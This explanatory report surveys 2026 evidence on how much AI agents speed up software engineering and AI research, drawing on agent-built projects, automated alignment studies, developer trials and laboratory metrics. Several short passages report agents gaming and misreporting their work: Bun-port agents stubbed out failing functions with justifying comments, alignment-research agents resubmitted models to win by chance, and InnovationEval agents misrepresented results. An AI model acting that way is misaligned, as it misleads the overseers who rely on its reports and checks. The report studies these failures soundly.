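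The premise isn't yet true for researchers. A laboratory could try to make up for weak ideas by running many copies, but its chips would limit how many. The laboratory in the earlier example, with 100,000 chips, could run a thousand projects of InnovationEval's size in 30 hours. Giving each of a million virtual engineers one such project would occupy all its chips for more than three years. Even the results of the thousand projects would be hard to use if agents reported them as Sol and Fable 5 did. If chance made only 5% of the useless methods look successful, the laboratory would have about 50 false discoveries to retest, along with any real ones.

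## Projects carried out by AI agents

Most benchmarks give one agent a task prepared in advance. A laboratory with a million virtual engineers would need large groups of them to work on the same project. In 2026 several companies and research teams tried this on a small scale and described what their agents produced.

Reports like these can show that agents can do something, such as write a working compiler in a group of 16. But one success doesn't show how often agents succeed, and people rarely publish failed projects. Most of the software reports also come from employees of companies that sell AI agents, although outsiders have examined some of the code.

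### Three large software projects

In January 2026 Cursor, a company that makes a code editor with built-in AI, announced that its agents had written a web browser. Hundreds of them worked on it for about a week, using OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Goldman (2026), in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*, reports Cursor's claim that nobody intervened. The browser was buggy and incomplete, and one of Cursor's engineers said he wouldn't replace Chrome with it.

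*Cursor is using AI to build the next Cursor* (Buntz, 2026) describes a demonstration in which a web browser built by Cursor's AI agents displays Wikipedia and CNN, with black boxes in place of some pictures. Cursor says the agents wrote over a million lines of code. The project's public files contain more than 3 million, but that count includes other people's code, test files and generated documentation. The agents also used existing software, including Servo, an open-source browser engine.

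Outside reviewers criticized the code. Software Improvement Group, a firm that assesses code quality, scored it 1.3 out of 5 for maintainability, which put it in the bottom 5% of the systems the firm compares. Gregory Terzian, who helps maintain Servo, called the code "a tangle of spaghetti" whose design could never support a real web engine. But he thinks AI could help build one if human experts set the patterns for the agents to follow.

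In February Anthropic published a similar experiment with a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a processor can run. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how 16 agents using Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 100,000-line compiler in two weeks for just under $20,000. It can compile the core of the Linux operating system and passes 99% of the tests in most standard collections.

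The title of InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* (2026) is fair, because Carlini left the programming to the agents but did a lot of work on their tests. He collected existing tests, watched for the agents' mistakes and wrote new tests to catch them. When agents kept breaking old features while adding new ones, he made the checks on each change stricter.

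The compiler has serious limits. Its programs run slower than those produced by GCC, a long-established compiler, even when all of GCC's optimisations are turned off. It also relies on GCC for one step in starting Linux on ordinary PC processors. Carlini tried hard to fix several such problems, but new features and repairs often broke something else. According to Willison (2026), Chris Lattner, who created the widely used LLVM compiler software, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. Lattner thinks AI now automates implementation, which makes design and long-term maintenance more important.

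The third project produced software that people now use every day. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, has worked for Anthropic since the company bought Bun in December 2025. In May 2026 he used an early version of Claude Fable 5 to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust. Bun had memory errors, many of which Rust's compiler catches automatically. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that the translation took 11 days and about 50 workflows. In a typical workflow, one agent wrote or fixed code, two others looked for mistakes, and a fourth applied the corrections.

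Sumner spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude before any coding began. He then tried the process on three of the 1,448 files. For most of the 11 days, he monitored the agents and adjusted their instructions. At one point, when functions wouldn't compile, agents replaced them with empty placeholders and wrote long comments to justify it. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within hours.

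The new version passed all of Bun's tests on every platform. Sumner's Bun report puts the cost at about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. It also lists 19 known cases where the port broke something that used to work, all since fixed. Anthropic has used the port in Claude Code, its coding agent, since June, and Willison found evidence of this in his own copy of Claude Code.

Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year to do the port by hand. That would mean he worked about 100 times as fast as he could have without AI. If he also spent the eight weeks before his report working full-time on the port, he was about 17 times as fast. But Bun would never have assigned three engineers to the port for a year. Sumner says the realistic alternative was to keep fixing bugs one at a time, so the agents saved much less labour than the comparison suggests.

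Cursor hasn't said what its browser cost to build, but Lin writes in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that the agents used trillions of tokens. The Bun port used about 79 billion tokens, mostly cached text, at an average of roughly $2 per million. At that price, each trillion tokens would cost about $2 million. Cursor used a different model, so its actual cost could be quite different, but the browser was probably by far the most expensive of the three projects.

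### How agents divide the work

Cursor's engineers first gave all their agents equal status. Each agent looked at a shared file, claimed a task and recorded its progress, and a lock prevented two agents from claiming the same task. Lin reports that agents held locks for too long or forgot to release them, so 20 agents did only as much work as two or three. With the parallelisation penalty used in the earlier examples, they would have done as much as four or five. A system without locks was more reliable, but the agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes.

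Cursor then gave the agents different jobs. Planners studied the code and created tasks, and workers completed them without keeping track of the rest of the project. At the end of each cycle, a judge decided whether to continue. Hundreds of workers could now change the same code with few conflicts. Cursor had also tried an agent that checked quality and resolved conflicts, but removed it because it caused more delays than it prevented. Removing that agent may be one reason the browser's code ended up so hard to maintain.

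Carlini's agents worked with hardly any organisation, and none of them planned or supervised. An agent claimed a task by creating a small text file, did the task, combined its work with the other agents' and deleted the file. Each failing compiler test was a separate problem, so the work was already divided, and an agent could check its solution by running the test again.

Working in parallel stopped helping when the agents tried to compile Linux, because that is one enormous task. All sixteen ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote each other's fixes, so they did no better than one agent would have.

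Carlini got around this by using GCC as a reference. He compiled most of Linux with GCC and a random selection of files with the agents' compiler. If the result worked, the bug was outside the selection. If it failed, an agent could switch some of the selected files back to GCC and try again. With 1,000 suspect files, halving the selection each time would find a single faulty file in about ten attempts. Different agents could now look for different bugs in different files. Some bugs appeared only when the agents' compiler handled two particular files together, and finding those took a further search.

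Sumner had both a reference program, the Zig version of Bun, and a test suite. The Zig version showed what each file should do, so agents could translate the files separately. They finished in about two days, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, though none of the translated code worked yet. Rust's compiler eventually listed about 16,000 errors, or 250 for each of the 64 agents that Sumner ran at the peak. The agents then turned to Bun's tests, which they could use unchanged because the tests are written in TypeScript rather than Zig or Rust. Two days after the first full run, the number of failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23.

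More than a million checks didn't catch every fault. Most of the 19 faults came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In one case, a function call was inside a debugging check, which Rust leaves out of the version for users, so the feature worked for developers but broke for some users.

Some engineering at AI laboratories has the same advantages. For example, when engineers move training code to a new kind of chip, the old code shows what the new code should compute. A laboratory could probably give such work to many virtual engineers. A new research idea has no older version to copy, so the agents need another way to tell whether they are making progress.

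### Research with a score to improve

Benchmarks can provide that feedback for some research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested this at Anthropic on ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). For each, five agents using Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to retrain a small model to behave better.

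Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method and wrote it up before seeing any results. Once another AI system had checked the code for cheating, the agent trained the model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program scored the result on three to five benchmarks and shared it with the other agents, which could build on the code. This went on for up to 48 hours.

Chen and colleagues scored each new method by what share of the gap between the original model and perfect behaviour it closed. They combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method had to improve on every benchmark to score above zero. They also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

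The agents found methods that worked for all ten behaviours. The gains carried over to a benchmark the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times as large. This is good evidence that the agents had found real improvements and hadn't just exploited the benchmarks.

To compare the agents with people, Chen and colleagues asked 28 researchers for ideas on seven of the ten behaviours. The researchers had an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety and could spend up to eight hours on each idea. After an average of 6.4 hours of searching, the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven behaviours.

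But the researchers never saw how their ideas performed, so they couldn't improve them. If the agents worked at a steady pace for the full 48 hours, they had tried about 20 methods after 6.4 hours, while the researchers had contributed about four ideas per behaviour. The agents' final score is also the best of roughly 150, which inflates it. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison, and note that researchers at leading laboratories might have had better ideas.

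An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers earned $150 an hour. At those rates, five agents could work for 48 hours for $960, less than the $1,200 a researcher would earn in eight hours. The chips for training cost extra, but 150 half-hour runs need only 75 chip-hours. A laboratory could afford many searches like this.

Human guidance didn't seem to help. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others, and both groups did about equally well. Sharing results may have mattered more. Agents working on sycophancy closed 23% of the gap when they could read each other's findings and 17% when they couldn't, though each figure comes from a single run.

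The agents cheated in 2.4% of their 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model to try to get a higher score by chance, much as agents did in InnovationEval. None of the attempts that involved cheating became a reported method.

In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, before it had received most of Anthropic's alignment training, which teaches a model to behave as intended. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 had raised the early version's score on a simulated behaviour test to 65%, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. This shows a model doing a useful part of the work of building a more capable one. It doesn't show that the agent could replace Anthropic's usual training, because the agent had optimised for that same test, which covered only the ten behaviours.

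Anthropic had already reported a large gain for agents on another alignment problem. Buntz reports that nine agents closed 97% of a performance gap in five days, while two human researchers had closed 23% in seven days. That problem also had a clear score. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that much alignment research has no clear score, and that agents could produce convincing work with serious errors that neither the agents nor people notice. A laboratory might then believe that an unsafe model is safe.

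Agents can also use scores to improve a model's abilities. ASI-Evolve, a system from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, repeatedly changes a model's design, training method or data, tests each change and uses the results to choose the next one. New Atlas' *Self-improving AI model has people talking* reports that ASI-Evolve redesigned the attention mechanism, the part of a language model that relates the words in a text to each other. The new design gained 0.97 points on a benchmark, while a human design had gained 0.34.

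The figures compare the size of the gains, not how quickly they were made, although New Atlas describes the result as improving nearly three times faster. People chose the goal and the main ideas. Xu Weixian, one of the researchers, called ASI-Evolve "an extremely efficient collaborative system" rather than a substitute for people.

### Research questions without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents much less information to work from. They took the main research questions from two papers and asked agents to answer them and write their own papers. The original papers were unpublished, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One question was about the personalities language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data is given data unlike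 what it was built for.

Each main run used Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and extra money for chips. The original authors then graded the resulting papers as they would submissions to a top conference. They gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The engineering went well. The agents ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented machines that kept crashing. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the software around the model, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. Most of the collaborators who made predictions beforehand had wrongly expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors.

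The agents' first ideas were also good, and resembled those the original authors had started with. But the agents dropped these ideas after weak tests on small, artificial or hand-picked data. The agent studying personalities had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five hours. The other rejected six approaches within 14 hours and, with most of its time left, argued that no solution could exist. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

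An AI reviewer had warned the agent about the same flaw. The reviewer never recommended accepting either paper, and found many of the problems the human experts later raised. The agents responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims instead of trying something new, and they stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent.

If AI reviewers can recognise good research, a laboratory could run thousands of such projects and keep the few that succeed. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't test whether AI reviewers can do this, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well.

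A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, worked on the question about tables of data. It used its whole budget in just over two days and also produced a paper without a new contribution. Unlike the agents in InnovationEval, none of the agents in the study seems to have misrepresented its results to make them look better.

Two questions are too few to estimate how often agents fail at open-ended research. The graders also knew that AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their team were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. The original authors had spent months on their papers, so a person with six days might well have failed too. Still, the agents didn't use up their budgets, which suggests that time and money weren't the main problem.

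### How many attempts failed

Other research agents have done better with reviewers who didn't know that AI had written the paper. The best-known is Sakana AI's The AI Scientist, which handles a whole paper from the idea to the finished text. According to Kirgis and colleagues, its second version had three papers reviewed for a workshop at a major AI conference in 2025. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and Sakana withdrew it, as agreed beforehand. Workshops usually have lower standards than the main conference, so the result shows that an AI system could write a passable small paper at least once.

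Sakana at least disclosed that it had submitted three papers. A developer could easily generate and submit many papers, then mention only those that got in. If each paper had a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submitted 20 would have an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted. Peer review also involves a lot of luck. When NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, had two committees judge the same papers, it found that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if they were reviewed again.

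Repeating a project with newer models is more informative than a single success. Carlini has given the compiler task to each of Anthropic's Claude 4 models. The early ones could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 wrote one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real program, and a few months later Opus 4.6 wrote one that compiled Linux. Some of that improvement may have come from Carlini designing better tests. Kirgis and colleagues also plan to repeat their study with newer models and more papers, which would show whether agents are improving as quickly at open-ended research as they have at programming.

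## Experiments and field studies of developers

Carlini and Sumner gave agents nearly all the programming on a single project. Most developers use AI in a job that also includes planning, reviewing colleagues' work and maintaining old software. To measure uplift in such a job, researchers need to know how much the same person would have done without AI. They have used randomised trials, company records and surveys, and their estimates range from a slowdown to a threefold speed-up.

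### A trial in which AI slowed developers down

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. Each developer listed real tasks in a project they already contributed to, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then flipped a simulated coin for each task to decide whether the developer could use AI on it. The developers completed 246 tasks, averaging about two hours each, and METR paid them $150 an hour.

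Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. They had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Outside experts predicted even larger savings, with economists estimating 39% and machine learning experts 38%.

The developers chose the tasks before the coin flip, so they had to do the same work either way. Researchers who count lines of code or finished changes can't be sure they are comparing the same amount of work, since AI may write longer code for the same result, and developers may split their work into smaller pieces.

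The developers predicted fairly well which tasks would take longest, but they misjudged how AI would affect their speed. Screen recordings show that with AI they spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, checking the output and doing nothing visible. Some said working with AI took less effort, which may be part of the reason it felt faster.

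These developers were unusually hard to help. They had worked on their projects for five years on average, and a typical project had over a million lines of code and strict standards. AI tools often missed unwritten rules that the developers knew, and the developers accepted fewer than 44% of the tools' suggestions. They slowed down more on the tasks they knew best. Becker and colleagues note that AI could still greatly speed up work on small new projects or unfamiliar code.

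The tools are also long out of date. Most of the developers used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet through Cursor's code editor, so the slowdown is weak evidence about AI in late 2026. The gap between perceived and measured speed is still a good reason to distrust developers' own estimates.

### Why METR could not repeat the trial

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, and published the results the following February (METR, 2026). AI cut the time per task by 18% for the returning developers and by 4% for the new ones, which would make them about 1.22 and 1.04 times as fast. Both confidence intervals included slowdowns of up to 9%.

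METR doesn't trust these estimates, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part for that reason. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made more people refuse.

One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Leaving out even a few such tasks could hide most of the effect. Suppose a developer submits nine tasks that each take two hours by hand, on which AI saves 4% of the time, and holds back one of the 20-hour tasks. The trial would record a saving of 4%, but over all ten tasks AI would cut the work from 38 hours to about 19. But without AI, the developer might never have done the 20-hour task, in which case AI didn't save 18 hours.

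The first trial had some of the same problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant recalls holding back tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. By the second trial, developers were also running several agents at once. They started an agent on one task and worked on another while they waited, so they had trouble saying how long either had taken.

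The tasks developers submitted give some idea of how large the missing effect might be. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and found a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save a lot of time. The developer with the largest estimated gain was 25% faster, though the highest of 57 estimates is bound to be partly luck. So the developers' expectations were at least partly right, but the gains were modest even where they expected large ones. The tasks they held back may have differed from those they submitted.

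METR believes AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but says its data are "only very weak evidence" for how much. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) makes a slightly stronger claim, describing the data as a sign that newer models cause "material acceleration". The more cautious wording fits the results better. METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, or assigning every developer the same tasks. It could also have each developer work entirely with or entirely without AI, but then even more of them would probably refuse to take part.

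### What company and GitHub records show

Researchers can study records of ordinary work instead of asking anyone to give up AI, but it is then hard to tell what would have happened without AI.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to double their productivity with AI within a year. The company measured productivity in pull requests, which are proposed sets of changes that colleagues normally review before merging them into the main code. By the end of the study, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90% of all pull requests as written by AI.

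Some of that increase may have had other causes. He and colleagues therefore compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, using coworkers whose AI use hadn't changed to correct for company-wide changes. Their main estimate is that AI raised output 1.46-fold. Output rose about 12% when developers first adopted AI, and rose further as they used it more.

The true effect could be higher or lower, and other statistical methods give average gains of 14% to 42%. Developers chose when to adopt AI and how much to use it, and the most productive people may have used it most, which would inflate the estimate. But correcting for company-wide changes can remove part of AI's effect, for example if a better model helps everybody in the same month.

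A target like this gives people a reason to split their work into more pull requests, but He and colleagues found that the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. That doesn't rule out splitting, because AI tends to write longer code. Longer working hours weren't the main explanation either, since extra working days accounted for at most a fifth of the gain.

Adopting AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. This fits METR's first trial, where developers worked on old, complicated projects. The company did not limit spending on AI tools, and He and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound for the industry.

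Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied a much larger group, more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for hosting code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier. They estimated the effects of autocomplete, agents that a developer supervises in real time and agents that work alone, then combined them. The table shows the results at each stage of making software.

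| Stage | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

People often adopt a new tool at the start of a busy period, which could make any tool look useful. To check for this effect, Demirer and colleagues looked at developers who adopted Docker, a popular tool without AI. Those developers' commits settled at 23% above the earlier level, far less than the gain from agents.

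The 2.8-fold increase in commits is an average of percentage changes, so people who rarely code have a large influence on it. Going from one commit a week to two counts as a 100% gain. For the most active quarter of developers, who made more than 20 commits a week on average, the gains from the three kinds of tool add up to only about 90%. Engineers at an AI laboratory probably resemble that group more closely.

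### Where the gain is lost

Each stage in the table combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two, so extra code is a poor substitute for the people who turn it into a product. If code and human effort had equal weight in the production function described earlier, unlimited code would raise the next stage's output by only 26%. The long-run limit is probably less strict, because the model holds human effort at the later stages fixed, while a company could move people from writing code to reviewing it.

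Review was the clearest bottleneck at the company He and colleagues studied. Pull requests rose 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold. The company coped mainly by using AI reviewers, and the share of pull requests they reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Some of the gain in output therefore came from less human checking.

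So far, this hasn't done the company any obvious harm. Developers merged 85% of pull requests at the end, compared with 91% before, and they didn't have to reverse a larger share of changes. But a lenient reviewer can keep the merge rate high, and a serious bug can go unnoticed for months. He and his colleagues could rule out a sudden collapse in quality, but not a slow decline.

Returns on AI spending also seem to have diminished sharply. Between July 2025 and April 2026, the company's monthly spending on Claude Code rose about 20-fold per developer, to $856, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold. Part of the Claude Code spending replaced spending on Cursor, which the company stopped using, so total spending on AI rose by less than 20-fold.

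Code can also need testing and finishing after AI has written the main part. METR tested agents on some projects from its first trial and found that they could often make a feature work but left out tests and documentation the project required. The agents used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and newer models do better. Someone still has to decide whether a change is good enough to keep, though.

People also decide what to build and when to release it, so release counts may understate the gain from AI. A team that publishes a new version every month would show no increase, even if each version contained twice as many improvements. Demirer and colleagues also don't count any contribution to releases from agents that work alone, because those agents can't publish releases themselves.

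The last loss is in demand for the new software. Demirer and colleagues examined four marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. Developers have published more new apps since mid-2025 in most of these marketplaces, but total use of new apps in the first three months after launch hasn't grown in any of them. More of the apps fail to find even a modest audience. The apps may not be very good, or people may need longer to discover them, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

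### Faster work and more valuable work

AI can speed up a task that wasn't worth much. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard for some data. Building it by hand would have taken much longer, but the project didn't really need the dashboard.

For this reason, METR asked 349 technical workers about both speed and value in a survey published in May 2026. The typical respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Asked how much more valuable AI made their work in their own eyes, or in those of their team or managers, respondents typically answered only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. METR considers value the better guide to how much an employee contributes to AI research.

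Even the lower figures may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to answer. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew how badly developers had misjudged their speed in the first trial. They may also have overcorrected, or AI may help less with the work they do. METR looked more closely at seven people who had given at least two answers of tenfold or more. It could see the public work of two, and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

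Survey respondents also estimated, in retrospect, that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when AI was slowing down developers in METR's first trial. The two groups were different people doing different work, so both results could be right. However, the developers in the trial thought AI made them 1.25 times as fast when they were working at 0.84 times their normal speed, an overestimate by a factor of about 1.5. If the survey respondents overestimated by as much, their threefold speed-up would really be twofold. This correction is rough, because there is no particular reason to expect the same error a year later with much better tools.

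### From software firms to AI laboratories

AI laboratories have some advantages over the company studied by He and colleagues. Their staff can use the strongest models, sometimes before anyone else, and better models seem to help. Among the earliest users of Claude Code on GitHub, the gain in commits rose sharply after Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025. Laboratories have released considerably stronger models since April 2026, when the company's records end.

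Much research code is also new, and researchers may throw it away after one experiment, so it doesn't have to be easy to maintain. A laboratory doesn't need to find customers for its internal tools, so it benefits immediately if an engineer makes training 5% faster. The weak demand for new apps therefore has little bearing on whether AI can speed up AI research.

Other parts of the work look less promising. The code for a laboratory's largest training runs is probably closer to the projects in METR's first trial, because it must meet high standards and depends on a lot of knowledge that only the staff have. The gain from faster coding is also limited because coding is only part of the work (Amdahl's law) and researchers must still wait for experiments, even though a laboratory has far more computing power than an ordinary software firm.

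Laboratories also face the shortage of reviewers. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use, and the share was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests with such signs. The gap disappears after adjusting for who contributed the code. But among "fleet operators", a group with especially low review rates, the share reviewed fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Laboratories may check their private code more carefully than their public code.

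Estimating uplift from the amount of code a laboratory writes is risky, because gains in code are partly lost before they reach a product. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, inferred from an eightfold rise in Anthropic's code output that AI had more than doubled what its researchers get done, though others at METR disagree. He assumed that each line was as useful as before. On GitHub, a 17-fold increase in lines of code came with only 1.3 times as many releases.

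All these studies measure people who use AI but still make many of the decisions themselves. A laboratory with a million virtual engineers would have to leave most of the review and many of the decisions to AI. If AI handled these reliably, much of the loss between writing code and releasing a product could disappear. The company in He and colleagues' study has given AI some of this work, but its engineers were building ordinary business software, where they can usually reverse a bad change. A subtle mistake in an AI experiment can lead researchers to the wrong conclusion, and they may not notice until they have spent months building on it.

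METR wants AI companies to run surveys like its own. It suggests asking about the value of people's work rather than their speed, and asking managers or productivity researchers before the people who use the tools.

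## What the laboratories measure about themselves

Outsiders see little of the work inside AI laboratories, so they rely heavily on what the companies choose to publish. Companies can easily count lines of code or running agents, but research progress is much harder to measure. The closest measures depend on someone's judgement of what counts as success.

### How much of the code AI writes

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites a statement by Alphabet, Google's parent company, that AI generates 50% of new code at Google. Google has since put the share at 75%. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025.

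A high share of AI-written code doesn't mean that engineers work much faster. Suppose an engineer who used to write 100 lines a day now writes 20 and has an AI system write the other 80. The AI share is 80% however long the engineer spends checking those 80 lines. If checking them takes as long as writing them did, the engineer is no faster. If they need no checking, the engineer codes up to five times as fast.

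He and colleagues studied a software company that labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI, but their main estimate of the gain in output was only 1.46-fold. The share of pull requests written by AI also can't go above 100%, so it will soon stop changing even if the gain in output keeps rising.

### What eight times as much code implies

Output per person has no such ceiling. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged on average eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity rather than quality. In July, Kwa tried to work out how large the gain in research could be. His simplest version goes as follows:

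1. Code output per person rose by a factor M, which is 8. Each new line is as useful as an old one.
2. Before AI, researchers spent a share β of their time coding, which Kwa sets at one half. AI speeds up the coding and nothing else.
3. Code and other work combine in a Cobb-Douglas formula, which means an elasticity of substitution of 1 between them. Researchers then keep dividing their time equally, and uplift is

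$$U = M^{\beta} = \sqrt{8} \approx 2.8$$

The figure of one half is roughly the median of the values that people told Kwa they found reasonable. If coding took only 30% of researchers' time, the same formula would give an uplift of 1.9.

The elasticity matters surprisingly little. The table shows what Kwa's model implies for other values, if researchers always divide their time to get the most research done.

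| Elasticity between code and other work | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.8 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.9 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.1 |

When the elasticity is 0.5, extra code is of little use without more of the other work, so researchers cut their coding time from 50% to 17%. To produce eight times as much code in a third of the time, they must code 23 times as fast. They spend the saved time on other work, which rises by two-thirds, and the two gains together give an uplift of 2.75. When the elasticity is 2, researchers spend most of their time coding, so a much smaller speed-up per hour explains the same amount of code. The effects on the uplift almost cancel out by coincidence, because the eightfold rise in output is close to the 7.4-fold rise at which they would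 cancel almost exactly.

Kwa also tried a version in which AI helps less with high-stakes code, such as the code for a large training run. If AI makes low-stakes coding 27 times as fast in this version, it makes high-stakes coding only three times as fast. The uplift falls to between 2.3 and 2.7.

All of this assumes that researchers divide their time sensibly. If the elasticity were zero, researchers who did so could at most double their code output, so Kwa takes the eightfold rise as evidence that code and other work can partly replace each other. One commenter pointed out that somebody who is sure code can't replace other work should instead conclude that Anthropic's staff are writing more code than is useful. They may enjoy writing it, and people also notice code output because it is easy to count. Anthropic says it doesn't reward staff for lines of code.

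AI may also use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's first developer trial, the ten developers who had tasks both with and without access to AI wrote about 1.8 times as much code when they could use it (confidence interval 1.2 to 2.6). Dividing the eightfold rise by 1.8 leaves a 4.4-fold rise, which puts Kwa's estimate of the uplift at around 2. He doubts that wordy code explains much more of the rise than this. Output per person at Anthropic was 2.5 times its old level in late 2025, when AI already wrote most of the code, and it more than doubled in the following quarter.

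Nate Rush, Kwa's colleague at METR who worked on that trial, thought Kwa had drawn too strong a conclusion from a single number. He suggested that AI code might be 1.5 times as long and about half of it might have very little value. That would leave about 2.5 times as much real code, and an uplift of 1.6. Commenters raised similar doubts. One thought most of the new code might belong to products such as Claude Code, which bring in money but don't directly advance research. Another, who writes software with agents, said good ideas for products had become the main bottleneck.

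Kwa's central estimate is 2.5. He notes that AI probably helps with more than code, and that making the other work just 1.3 times as fast would raise his simple estimate from 2.8 to 3.2. It's unclear from the published figures whether he or Rush is closer, but Anthropic could narrow the range by, for example, having a model delete every line it can from samples of old and new code without changing what the code does.

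An uplift of 2.8 would still not double the pace of progress. Kwa uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which labour has a weight of 0.55 and compute 0.45. With compute unchanged, an uplift of 2.8 would make research about 1.8 times as fast, and doubling the pace would take an uplift of 3.5. With Rush's numbers, research would be 1.3 times as fast. Anthropic's statement in April that AI was well short of doubling the pace of its progress therefore fits both estimates.

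### Whether Claude succeeds and chooses well

Anthropic also tracks how often Claude finishes what its staff ask for. On the most open-ended tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A Claude model counts a session as a success if Claude clearly did the task without correction. If the engineer misses a bug, the judging model may well miss it too.

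Another test measures judgement. Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions where a researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate model, which could see how the session ended, then chose between the researcher's step and Claude's. In November 2025 it chose the best Claude model's step 51% of the time, and in April 2026 it chose Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

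Anthropic acknowledges that beating people at their worst moments is an easy test. In 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the models' choices beat the researcher's only about 20% of the time. At those rates, Claude's choices would be better overall only if researchers chose badly in more than two-thirds of their decisions. But researchers don't have to follow every suggestion, and a model that often spots wrong turns could save them days of work if they can tell its good suggestions from its bad ones.

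### How much of the work Claude leads

In September 2026 Anthropic published the R&D Automation Index, a prototype measure of its whole research process. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises.

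Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. None was at AL5, where an AI system would find a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy the solution by itself.

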